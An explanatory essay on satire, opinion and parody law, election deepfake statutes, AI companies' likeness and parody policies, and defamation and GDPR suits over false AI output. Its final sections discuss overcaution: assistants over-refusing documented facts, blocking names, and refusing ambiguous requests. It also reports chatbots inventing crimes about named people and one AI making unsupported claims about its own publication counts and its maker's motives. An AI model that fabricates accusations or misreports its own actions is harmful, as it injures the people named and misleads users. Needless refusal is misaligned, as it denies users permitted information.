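In the 1960s Charles Bresler, a property developer, wanted permission to build more homes on some of his land in Greenbelt, Maryland, while the city wanted to buy another plot from him for a school. Residents at council meetings called his bargaining "blackmail", and the local newspaper reported it. Bresler sued, saying the paper had accused him of a crime, and a jury awarded him $17,500. The Supreme Court overturned the award in *Greenbelt Cooperative Publishing v. Bresler* (1970). It reasoned that the articles had described his proposals accurately, so even a careless reader would have seen that "blackmail" was "rhetorical hyperbole" about a tough negotiator. Had the articles left out the negotiations, the word might well have read as an accusation of crime.

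*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a parody of a Campari advertising campaign in which celebrities discussed their "first time" trying the drink. In the magazine's version, the minister Jerry Falwell described drunken incest with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print at the foot of the page not to take it seriously. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the page as describing real events, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

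The Supreme Court threw out that award too. A public figure who sues over the distress caused by a publication must show that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice, as in a libel suit. Falwell had proposed an exception for sufficiently outrageous parody. Chief Justice William Rehnquist replied that jurors would apply such a standard according to their tastes or their dislike of the speaker, and that political cartoonists had always meant to hurt their targets.

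Two years later Rehnquist wrote for the Court in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), which limits how far the word "opinion" protects a writer. Michael Milkovich coached a high-school wrestling team in Ohio that got into a brawl at a match. After he testified about it, a newspaper columnist wrote that anyone who had been at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich had lied under oath. The Ohio courts treated the column as opinion. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution has no separate exemption for opinion, because "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts to support the charge, and it can do as much damage as calling him a liar outright. Evidence could show whether Milkovich had lied, but nobody could prove or disprove the Court's other example, a remark that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin.

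So adding "I think" to a checkable claim makes no difference, but showing readers the grounds for the claim can help. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, accepted the majority's test but thought the column was plainly guesswork, because the columnist had explained what he was guessing from. Many lower courts reason similarly. "I think the parade's organiser stole the deposits" implies that the writer knows something readers don't. "She had the deposits on Friday and couldn't produce them on Monday, so I think she stole them" lets readers judge the inference, and is much safer if both facts are true and the writer has left out nothing important.

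### Value judgments in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights starts by asking whether anyone could prove the statement. In 1975 Peter Michael Lingens, a magazine publisher in Vienna, accused Chancellor Bruno Kreisky of "the basest opportunism" for defending a party leader who had served in the SS. Kreisky brought a private prosecution. Under Austrian law Lingens could escape conviction only by proving that his words were true, and the courts fined him. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the Court unanimously found a violation of Article 10. It reasoned that value judgments, unlike facts, can't be proved, so Lingens could not have met the requirement.

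The Court later held in *Jerusalem v. Austria* (2001) that a value judgment may be excessive if it has no factual basis. Susanne Jerusalem, a Vienna councillor who had called two associations sects with a totalitarian character, still won because the Austrian courts had refused to hear her evidence. French courts convicted the novelist Mathieu Lindon of defamation for a novel about a racist murder that called the far-right politician Jean-Marie Le Pen the "chief of a gang of killers". The Grand Chamber accepted the conviction in 2007 by thirteen votes to four, partly because the phrase lacked a sufficient factual basis. An American court would probably have treated the phrase as hyperbole, which needs no factual basis.

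Satire usually gets more protection. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the Court protected the exhibition of a painting that showed public figures in sexual positions, with heads cut from newspaper photographs, a scene nobody could have taken for real. English libel law reaches similar results with its own ordinary-reader test. When Elton John sued the *Guardian* over a spoof diary published under his name, a judge ruled in 2008 that no reasonable reader would have thought John wrote it.

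But a comic setting does not protect everything. At a show in Paris in 2008, the comedian Dieudonné M'Bala M'Bala invited the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson on stage to receive a prize for insolence from an actor dressed as a concentration camp prisoner, with a yellow star. French courts fined Dieudonné €10,000 for publicly insulting Jews. In *M'Bala M'Bala v. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint under Article 17, which prohibits using rights to destroy rights. It found that the evening had stopped being entertainment and become something like a political meeting, and that hatred disguised as art can be as dangerous as an open attack.

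The decision lets courts disregard the label "satire", but it also requires them to judge what a performer meant. That is easier when the performer's guest is a convicted denier than when a comedian makes a denier's argument in character.

### Whether satire needs a label

American law has no general rule that a parody must be labelled as one, as the *Hustler* parody was in small print. However, a man in Ohio went to jail after he published a parody without a label.

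In March 2016 Anthony Novak created a Facebook page that closely imitated the page of the Parma police department. Its slogan was "We no crime", and it announced a recruitment drive that discouraged minorities from applying. When the real department warned the public about the fake, Novak copied the warning onto his own page and deleted comments revealing that it was a joke. Eleven people called the police about the page, which he took down within twelve hours. Officers arrested him under a law against using a computer to disrupt police work. He spent four days in jail, and a jury later acquitted him.

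Novak sued. In 2019 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let much of his case go ahead, remarking that a parody need not announce itself as one and that a few people's confusion does not determine whether something is parody. But in *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022) it ruled for the officers without deciding whether the page was lawful parody. They had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law, and no earlier case had established that deleting the comments or copying the warning was protected speech.

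*The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, filed a brief urging the Supreme Court to take the case. It argued that parody works by imitating a serious form so well that readers briefly believe it, then notice the absurdity and laugh at the form and at themselves. A disclaimer at the top prevents readers from believing it at first. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

The brief is persuasive about people who read the whole piece, but less so about those who see only a fragment or don't know the publication. Most Americans recognise *The Onion*'s name as a sign of satire, but in 2012 the website of China's *People's Daily* reprinted an *Onion* article naming Kim Jong Un the sexiest man alive.

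The Supreme Court of Texas considered an unlabelled hoax of this kind in *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004). After a judge jailed a thirteen-year-old over a violent Halloween essay, a Dallas weekly published an invented story that she had also jailed a six-year-old for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The story ran as news, with a made-up quotation from the district attorney, and some readers believed it. The judge and the district attorney sued, but the court ruled for the newspaper because a reasonable reader would have noticed the story's growing absurdities.

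The court also had to adapt the actual malice test. Satirists know their quotations are invented, so under the usual wording they would all be at fault. The Texas judges asked instead whether the newspaper knew, or recklessly ignored, that readers could reasonably take the article as fact.

### Laws against political deepfakes

Realistic AI-generated voices and pictures make imitation easier and absurdity harder to notice, and more than twenty American states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. The best-known challenge to such laws concerns a mock campaign advertisement published in July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan". In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the ultimate diversity hire. Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and on September 17 signed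 two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to their own account of the case, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

One of the laws, AB 2839, covered media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person" to be authentic, and let anyone who received such media sue. Parody was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer saying it had been digitally manipulated. Kohls's lawyers say the required text would have been too big to fit on his videos.

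Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 on August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. His reasons show why a reasonable-person test was not enough to save the law. It went further than the defamation and fraud rules California compared it to. Defamation law does not cover harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects", and fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result, while AB 2839 punished content merely "reasonably likely" to do harm. The law was also one-sided, because it could apply to a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe but not to one of the same candidate rescuing a child.

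Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, but he thought California should have relied on fact-checking and counterspeech before turning to censorship. He also thought forced disclaimers would "kill the joke". The state could not say whether Kohls's video broke the law, which helped persuade him that the law was too vague.

The other law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove political deepfakes that users reported. Some critics feared that platforms would avoid litigation by rejecting anything with a hint of satire, according to Legal Newsline. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez struck the law down earlier the same month. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California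 appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no decision from the appeals court, and the latest filing it lists is an answering brief of March 11, 2026, which defends the ruling on AB 2655.

Minnesota's law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake near an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result, if the fake is realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged it. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. She found that Kohls had no standing to sue, because he labels his videos as parody and a reasonable person would not believe them, and that Franson had waited too long. Under the ruling, labelled parody is fairly safe in Minnesota, but deadpan parody could still be prosecuted. The ruling does not decide whether the law is constitutional.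 X brought its own challenge in April 2025. The state will have to overcome the Eighth Circuit's decision in *281 Care Committee*, which struck down an earlier Minnesota law on campaign falsehoods.

Hawaii banned people from recklessly distributing deceptive political media without a disclaimer from February of each election year until the vote. The Babylon Bee, a satirical site that had also sued California, challenged the ban, and a federal judge struck it down in early 2026.

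Opponents of such laws think they are unnecessary. *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), an article by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, argues that existing laws on fraud, defamation and election interference apply whatever tool the offender uses. Those laws cover a deepfake that libels a candidate or sends voters to the wrong polling station, but not one that simply changes votes, since, as Mendez pointed out, intent to manipulate voters is not fraud. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, agrees that current doctrine protects most AI-generated political falsehood but considers this a failing. She thinks the First Amendment is becoming a general veto on laws meant to protect democracy.

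### Europe's disclosure rule

The European Union requires the kind of label that Mendez rejected, with an allowance for humour. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The rule does not apply to private hobbyists. The Act defines deepfakes as images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

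The maker of a deepfake that is part of an "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional work must still disclose it, but only in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A comedy programme could presumably put the notice in its credits instead of across a politician's face. This answers much of *The Onion*'s complaint, but the word "evidently" does not fit satire that is funny only if readers don't recognise it at once. A fake news bulletin that reveals the joke only in its last ten seconds may therefore need the ordinary notice, which would spoil the ending.

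Article 50 has a different rule for text. People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A satirical newspaper with an editor can easily qualify for this exception.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendment to the Act kept that date for people who publish deepfakes, but gave companies whose generative systems were already on the market until December 2, 2026 to meet a separate duty under the same article to add machine-readable marks to their output. Violations can carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

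### Company clauses on parody and likeness

Anthropic's exemption also depends on disclosure. It covers "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" and is much like AB 2839's exception without the rules on font size. It would not cover Novak's page or the Dallas story about the six-year-old, even though the Texas court found that story lawful. It is less clear whether an article's absurdity could count as disclosure.

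The exemption applies only to the ban on impersonation. Anthropic's separate clause on elections forbids content that falsely appears to come from a candidate, "including fabricated statements", and has no exception for satire. A clearly labelled spoof speech doesn't need one, because it does not falsely appear to come from anyone, but an unlabelled spoof might appear to be the candidate's own words, however silly it is.

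OpenAI has no parody exemption. It prohibits using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The word "could" sets a lower threshold than the reasonable-reader test. Kohls's advertisement was labelled and ridiculous, and American law protects it. But it used a convincing copy of Harris's voice and was also shared without its label, so OpenAI's clause probably prohibits it. Anthropic would probably let Kohls use Claude to write the script.

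A crude caricature confuses nobody, so it satisfies that clause, but it may still break a different contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, bar users from using its image and video features "to reproduce the likeness of any person without express consent", even if nobody could mistake the result for reality. These terms prevail where they conflict with a user's main agreement. Read literally, they forbid someone to upload a senator's photograph and ask for a cartoon with an enormous nose, a long-established form of political satire.

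OpenAI has not always taken this line in practice. When it launched image generation in 2025, it created an opt-out list for public figures so that it would not have to judge who was "important enough" for protection, according to the essay *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. In October 2025 it stopped its video app, Sora, from depicting Martin Luther King after his estate complained. The company acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures but thought that families should ultimately control how others use a likeness, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reported. Sora closed in April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

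Control over a likeness resembles the American right of publicity, which lets people stop others from exploiting their name or image commercially. Such control has little to do with falsehood. Courts often make exceptions for parody in right-of-publicity cases too. The people who most want to stop a parody are usually its targets, so by giving families the final say, OpenAI offers them more than Falwell got from the Supreme Court.

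### Opinion in the behaviour documents

Behaviour documents separate facts from values in roughly the way the Strasbourg court does, but they do so to guide how an assistant answers rather than to decide, as a court would, whether someone is liable.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant to answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, from reliable evidence. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should describe the laws and the competing views without taking a side. It should give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, so it need not give a fringe theory equal weight. But it should not pretend to be neutral about fundamental human rights, and if asked whether genocide is justified, it should say plainly that genocide is wrong.

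Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude similarly keeps its own opinions on divisive political questions to itself by default, as a professional dealing with the public might. Anthropic warns that this does not excuse false balance where the evidence is clear.

The difficult questions mix fact and opinion. The answer to "Did the library cuts ruin the town?" depends on facts about visits, closures and spending, and on a judgment about what counts as ruin. *Lingens* and *Milkovich* both suggest separating the two, and an assistant can do the same by giving the figures and then setting out how people weigh them. An assistant withholds facts from the user if it treats the whole question as opinion, and presents its own judgment as a finding if it treats the whole question as factual.

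Users can also ask for only one side of an argument. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer cites industrialisation in his favour but notes that his policies killed millions, and OpenAI treats a refusal as a mistake. Subject to its usage policies, OpenAI also lets a business instruct its assistant to speak as an opponent of affirmative action. The assistant then answers "No" when a user asks whether it believes in the policy. Unlike a newspaper columnist's readers, who know they are reading a column, the user may not know about the instruction.

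### One quotation in three settings

Suppose someone invents this quotation for a senator who voted to cut library budgets and is running for re-election: "I have nothing against libraries. I just don't see why they need books."

A humour site prints it under a "satire" banner, in an article where she also proposes filling swimming pools with photographs of water. No reasonable reader would think she really said this, so American libel law protects it. A European court would very likely treat it as satire with a factual basis in her vote. Anthropic's exemption covers it. OpenAI's likeness clause does not obviously apply to written words, and nobody is being deceived.

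Now a website designed like a local newspaper runs the quotation as a short news item, with no banner and no swimming pools, hoping to fool readers for a moment. The Texas newspaper won because its story grew steadily more absurd, but this item has only one odd sentence, which readers could believe a politician said. An American court could rule for either side. If it decided that readers would reasonably believe the item, the senator would still have to prove that the writer knew this or recklessly ignored it, at least under the Texas approach, and that the quotation harmed her reputation. Anthropic's exemption no longer applies, because nothing discloses the joke, and its election clause on "fabricated statements" probably prohibits the item. OpenAI's ban on deceit might also cover it, if briefly fooling readers counts. If the item included a cloned recording of the senator's voice, OpenAI's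 likeness clause would apply as well.

Finally, a stranger crops the quotation and the senator's photograph out of the humour site's article and posts the image during the campaign. Readers cannot tell that it was a joke. A stranger who knows the quotation is invented and wants people to believe it acts with the actual malice that *Sullivan* requires, and both companies' rules would forbid using their assistants to make the image. A stranger who thinks the quotation is real is in a better position, because an honest mistake is not actual malice. The humour site is probably safe, because courts judge the article as the site published it.

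An assistant asked to write the quotation would produce the same thirteen words each time. OpenAI's satirical-statistics example depends on whether the user expects the truth, and a user who asks for something made up never expects it to be true. The reasonable-reader test depends on the audience, which the assistant can't see. The assistant can ask where the text will appear or suggest a label, but a user who plans to crop the label off has no reason to say so.

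## Who is liable when an assistant states something false about a person

People can sue a newspaper that falsely reports that they have a criminal record. AI assistants sometimes produce similar false claims, known as hallucinations, because they generate text from statistical patterns and can produce a fluent, detailed statement that no source supports. An assistant has no money or legal personality, so the injured person has to sue the company that runs it. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the First Amendment does not bar such suits. In June 2026, the law professor Eugene Volokh counted the eighth and ninth libel claims over AI output in American courts (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

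Suppose a resident asks an assistant about the organiser of the harvest parade, and it falsely replies that she went to prison for stealing the vendors' deposits. To win a defamation suit against the company behind the assistant in the United States, the organiser would have to show that the statement reached someone else, that a reader would take it as fact, that it was false, that the company was at fault and, in most cases, that the statement harmed her. Courts developed these requirements for human authors and editors.

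### Publication

In libel law, "publication" means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. Unlike a newspaper, which prints thousands of identical copies, an assistant writes a new answer for each user and shows it only to that user. If only the organiser gets the false story, by asking about herself, nobody has published it. If even one resident gets it, that counts as publication, but the organiser may never find out.

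Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over answers from its AI products, which included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he took part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Part of his evidence of publication was an alleged answer from the AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust one answer from a system he accused of constantly making things up.

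In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit on July 24, 2026. Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether the plaintiff's account is possible, and she thought Google's AI might conceivably count its users and report the number correctly. The AI's figure is unlikely to hold up under closer examination, since chatbots don't normally have access to other people's conversations. Starbuck's better evidence is that two people, whom he has not named, approached him in 2025 about things a Google tool had told them.

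The user can be liable too. A resident who posts the assistant's answer on a neighbourhood forum publishes it himself, and a court could find him careless for not checking it. The think tank AEI makes the same point about journalists who rely on a tool known for errors. If a user asks the assistant to draft a false accusation and then posts it, he is the more obvious defendant.

### Whether a reader takes the answer as fact

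On May 3, 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT instead described a nonexistent case in which the group's founder accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its funds as its treasurer. It also made up the text of the complaint. Walters had never been the treasurer. He sued OpenAI, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025 without a trial.

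The court first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts". He knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings about it, and was asking about a lawsuit more recent than its training data. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Few people who look up a stranger know that much, so the same answer might well have been defamatory if a prospective employer had read it.

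It is harder to decide how much the warnings should count. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) compares OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". American law doesn't generally excuse the gossip, just as *Milkovich* does not excuse a writer who adds "in my opinion". A chatbot's warning is less informative than the gossip's because it appears with every answer, so it doesn't help a reader find the false ones. Goldman notes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing these suits.

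A federal judge in Chicago, Thomas Durkin, took a different view of search results in *Keene v. Google* on September 14, 2026. James Keene was a prison informant who helped the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and later wrote a memoir about it. In 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, described Keene as serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women, apparently because of confusion with Hall.

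Google argued that its Overviews carry a warning that they "may include mistakes" and that readers could check the linked Wikipedia page, which did not contain the claims. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Durkin set the warning aside for now because Keene's lawyers said it had not appeared in their test searches. He distinguished *Walters*, reasoning that someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts, not a piece of AI writing. He also thought that linking to a source makes a summary look more reliable. The distinction between search engines and chatbots may not last, since people now ask ChatGPT the same questions and get answers with links.

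### Falsity

Pure inventions are easy to classify, and Google did not claim that the statements about Starbuck were true. A model's distortions of a real record are harder to classify. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and was sentenced to ten years, though the conviction was later expunged. Durkin let the suit continue over the supposed life sentence, but not over a statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which was at least close to the truth. Keene's amended complaint of October 14 objects to newer Overviews that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and added weapons to his conviction, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Under *Masson*, each of these descriptions would count as false only if its error gave readers a different view of him than the truth would.

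The two suits that Volokh reported in June 2026 are also of this kind. The plaintiffs say that AI summaries overstated the allegations in published documents, a common complaint against newspapers. He contrasts them with *Battle v. Microsoft*, in which an AI had merged documents about two people with similar names. Each half of such an answer can be accurate, and the answer is false only because it attributes both halves to one person.

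### Fault in a system without a mind

*Sullivan* requires public figures to prove what the speaker knew, and *Gertz* lets private people win by proving carelessness. But a model has no state of mind that a court knows how to examine, and nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does. Plaintiffs therefore have to prove fault by the people who built the system or by those who learned of its errors and did nothing.

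Walters tried the first approach, arguing that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to prevent such errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut this. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it.

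The court also held that Walters was a public figure who had to prove actual malice, and it found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Walters had objected that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT made one up, and that a defendant can't turn someone into a public figure by inventing a scandal about him. That is a good argument, but he would have lost on negligence even without the higher standard.

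A complaint to the company can supply that knowledge. In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh restates his argument that a company may be liable even under the actual-malice standard if someone alerts it that its software keeps producing a specific false statement and it does not take prompt, reasonable steps to stop it. The complaint gives a court a human state of mind to examine, because an employee has now read the falsehood, which was previously only a tendency in the model, and can check whether it is true. Volokh also thinks private people could recover proven losses by showing that the company designed its system carelessly.

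Starbuck relies heavily on notice, meaning that Google had been told its AI was making false statements about him. In December 2023 he complained publicly on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. Google's spokesman said the claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But the 22 statements listed in the suit all date from August 14, 2025 or later.

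When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the guilty state of mind. Google argued that letters to its lawyers don't show its engineers' state of mind. Adams answered that no one has yet worked out who is "responsible" for an AI's output, and that the evidence might show that the legal department is. She also let Starbuck rely on the AI's statement that Google had deliberately engineered it to be biased against him, a theory she called "sensational". That statement is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a model has no obvious access to information about them.

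The weak point is the content of the letters, which Adams had not seen. If they mentioned only invented assaults, they would not show that anyone at Google expected the AI to say in October that he had shot a man. Keene may have a stronger case on this point. He says that he complained about the life sentence in May 2025, that Google apologised, and that an Overview repeated the claim on June 15, 2026. But he too must prove actual malice, and Google could still show that it made a reasonable attempt to fix the problem and failed.

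### Damage

Walters admitted that he had lost nothing, which was another ground for ruling against him. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, the ABA Journal reported. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, counts three independent reasons for the result: no defamatory meaning, no fault and no recoverable damages. The case therefore only weakly supports the idea that disclaimers alone protect a company. It is also a trial court's decision, which other courts need not follow.

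Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a more conventional claim to damages. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The state had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, claiming in a letter served with the complaint that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024.

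Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that it had asked too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). If the Minnesota courts treat Wolf River as a private business, it will need to prove only negligence. The case could then test what a careful developer should do to keep its system from inventing lawsuits, a question *Walters* left open.

### Section 230

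Section 230 shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. It applies only to information "provided by another information content provider", and it defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes a new accusation seems to fit that definition, and speakers in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), including Volokh, conclude that the immunity does not cover AI-generated content.

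According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued in 2023 that users should bear the liability instead, because output depends entirely on what they ask for. This makes sense for a user who dictates a libel, but Riehl asked for a summary of a lawsuit and typed nothing about embezzlement. Another argument is that a model only rearranges other people's words. Volokh answers that people do the same and are still liable for the result, a point Starbuck's lawyer repeats in the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*.

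Courts have said little so far about whether Section 230 immunity covers text that an AI generates. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a court refused in March 2026 to apply the immunity because Facebook's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements. The court later dismissed the case because federal securities law overrode the claims, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit. An assistant that quotes someone else's post word for word would have a stronger claim to immunity than one that summarises the post and adds an accusation of a crime.

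### The German injunctions

In Germany, a person or company does not have to prove that a speaker was careless to get a court order against repeating a false and damaging statement. Fault matters only if they also want damages.

In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI at the request of Campact, a German campaigning organisation. Grok had falsely posted on X that taxpayers funded Campact, which relies on donations. The court held xAI responsible because the company had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it through Grok's account. An American court might have dismissed the claim at once, since saying that an organisation receives public money does not obviously harm its reputation.

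The regional court in Munich gave fuller reasons on May 28, 2026, in case 26 O 869/26. When people searched for either of two publishers and accepted Google's suggestion to add "scam," the AI Overview associated the publisher with scams, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The system had confused the publishers with other companies. Techdirt reports that the court treated the claims as Google's own statements because none of the linked pages made the connection, and that it rejected the argument that users could check them. The court also held that offering AI research is mainly a business activity and only secondarily an exercise of free expression.

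The publishers had sent Google a warning letter, but Google had not promptly stopped similar claims. Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) reports that the court stressed that only Google can adjust the system that produces the claims. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that Google must pay 80 percent of the costs and faces fines of up to about $285,000 if it repeats the claims. Google announced in June that it would appeal.

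Volokh thinks an American court would analyse the Munich facts in much the same way, though a temporary injunction would be harder to get. Techdirt warns that chatbot companies might leave any country that follows the ruling, because nobody can make AI answers entirely reliable. But the order covers particular claims about two publishers, and Google can comply by blocking those claims. That is difficult because German injunctions usually also cover rewordings with the same essential meaning, and a model can reword a claim in many ways.

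### The data-protection route

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inaccurate personal data whether or not it is libellous. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. A wrong date of birth harms nobody's reputation, so in most places it is lawful but false speech, yet it is still inaccurate personal data. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it, which would also suppress other information about the person.

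The second complaint by noyb, filed in Norway in March 2025, was much more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The story included correct details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. A libel suit might have failed because libel requires publication to someone else, and Holmen may have been the only person who saw the answer. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI connected it to web search, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

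Regulators disagree about whether a language model stores personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that it does not, so people can demand correction of its output but not of the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said later that year that the answer depends on the model. The board's task force said in May 2024 that warning users about errors is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

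| | American libel law | German injunction | GDPR accuracy complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | Living people and organisations | People and organisations | Living people only |
| Must someone else have seen the statement? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Must the company be at fault? | Yes | No | Only for a fine |
| Must it damage a reputation? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Usual result | Damages | An order not to repeat it | An order to correct or erase it, or a fine |

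### How liability shapes company rules

Some of the steps companies take about false statements are meant to protect them against these claims. Disclaimers, the easiest of these steps, helped OpenAI in Georgia but did not end the suits in Delaware and Chicago, and they count for little under the GDPR. In its terms, OpenAI also tells users to check its output and not to use output about a person for decisions such as hiring or lending.

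Blocking a name reliably prevents the libel, but it is cruder because it also prevents true answers about the person and about anyone with the same name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that did not exist.

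The notice argument makes a complaints process more valuable, since an ignored letter can become evidence of actual malice. It also gives companies a reason to give in to complaints. If a contractor with a real record of fraud writes to say that the assistant is defaming him, blocking his name is much easier than investigating. A federal appeals court gave this as a reason for reading Section 230 broadly in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). It thought that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would remove whatever people complained about. If the immunity doesn't cover assistants, the companies that run them face the same pressure.

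Legal risk also explains why an assistant might be more careful about a living dentist than about Napoleon, since American and English law do not let anyone sue for libelling the dead. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to weigh legal and financial harm to the company. But an assistant that won't discuss a senator's well-documented conviction is over-refusing, because reporting it accurately is not libel.

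Other rules on falsehood cover statements that nobody can sue over. If the assistant falsely tells a resident that ten thousand people came to a parade, or that the Moon landings were staged, nobody has a legal claim, but OpenAI's preference for no answer over a confident wrong one still applies. Anthropic's clause on misleading information covers both kinds of statement, since it lists events as well as people and organisations, who can sue. A company can learn of many libels from the people it has injured, but nobody sends a legal notice about a wrong crowd figure, so the company has to look for that kind of error itself.

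## What assistants refuse in practice

An assistant applying a rule on falsehood can do more than comply or refuse. Asked for the post about ten thousand people at the harvest parade, it could write the post, decline, leave out the number, replace it with eight hundred, or write the post and add a warning. Developers now train models to give such partial answers. OpenAI introduced a method called "safe completions" with GPT-5 to reduce outright refusals. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 answered ambiguous requests with general information more often than its predecessor, which was more likely to refuse them.

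An assistant can fail its own rules by over-refusing or by writing what they forbid. It can also treat similar requests differently, for example by writing a flyer against one country's president but not another's. A test for only one of these failures can mislead, because an assistant can avoid writing anything forbidden by declining every request, or avoid over-refusing by granting every request.

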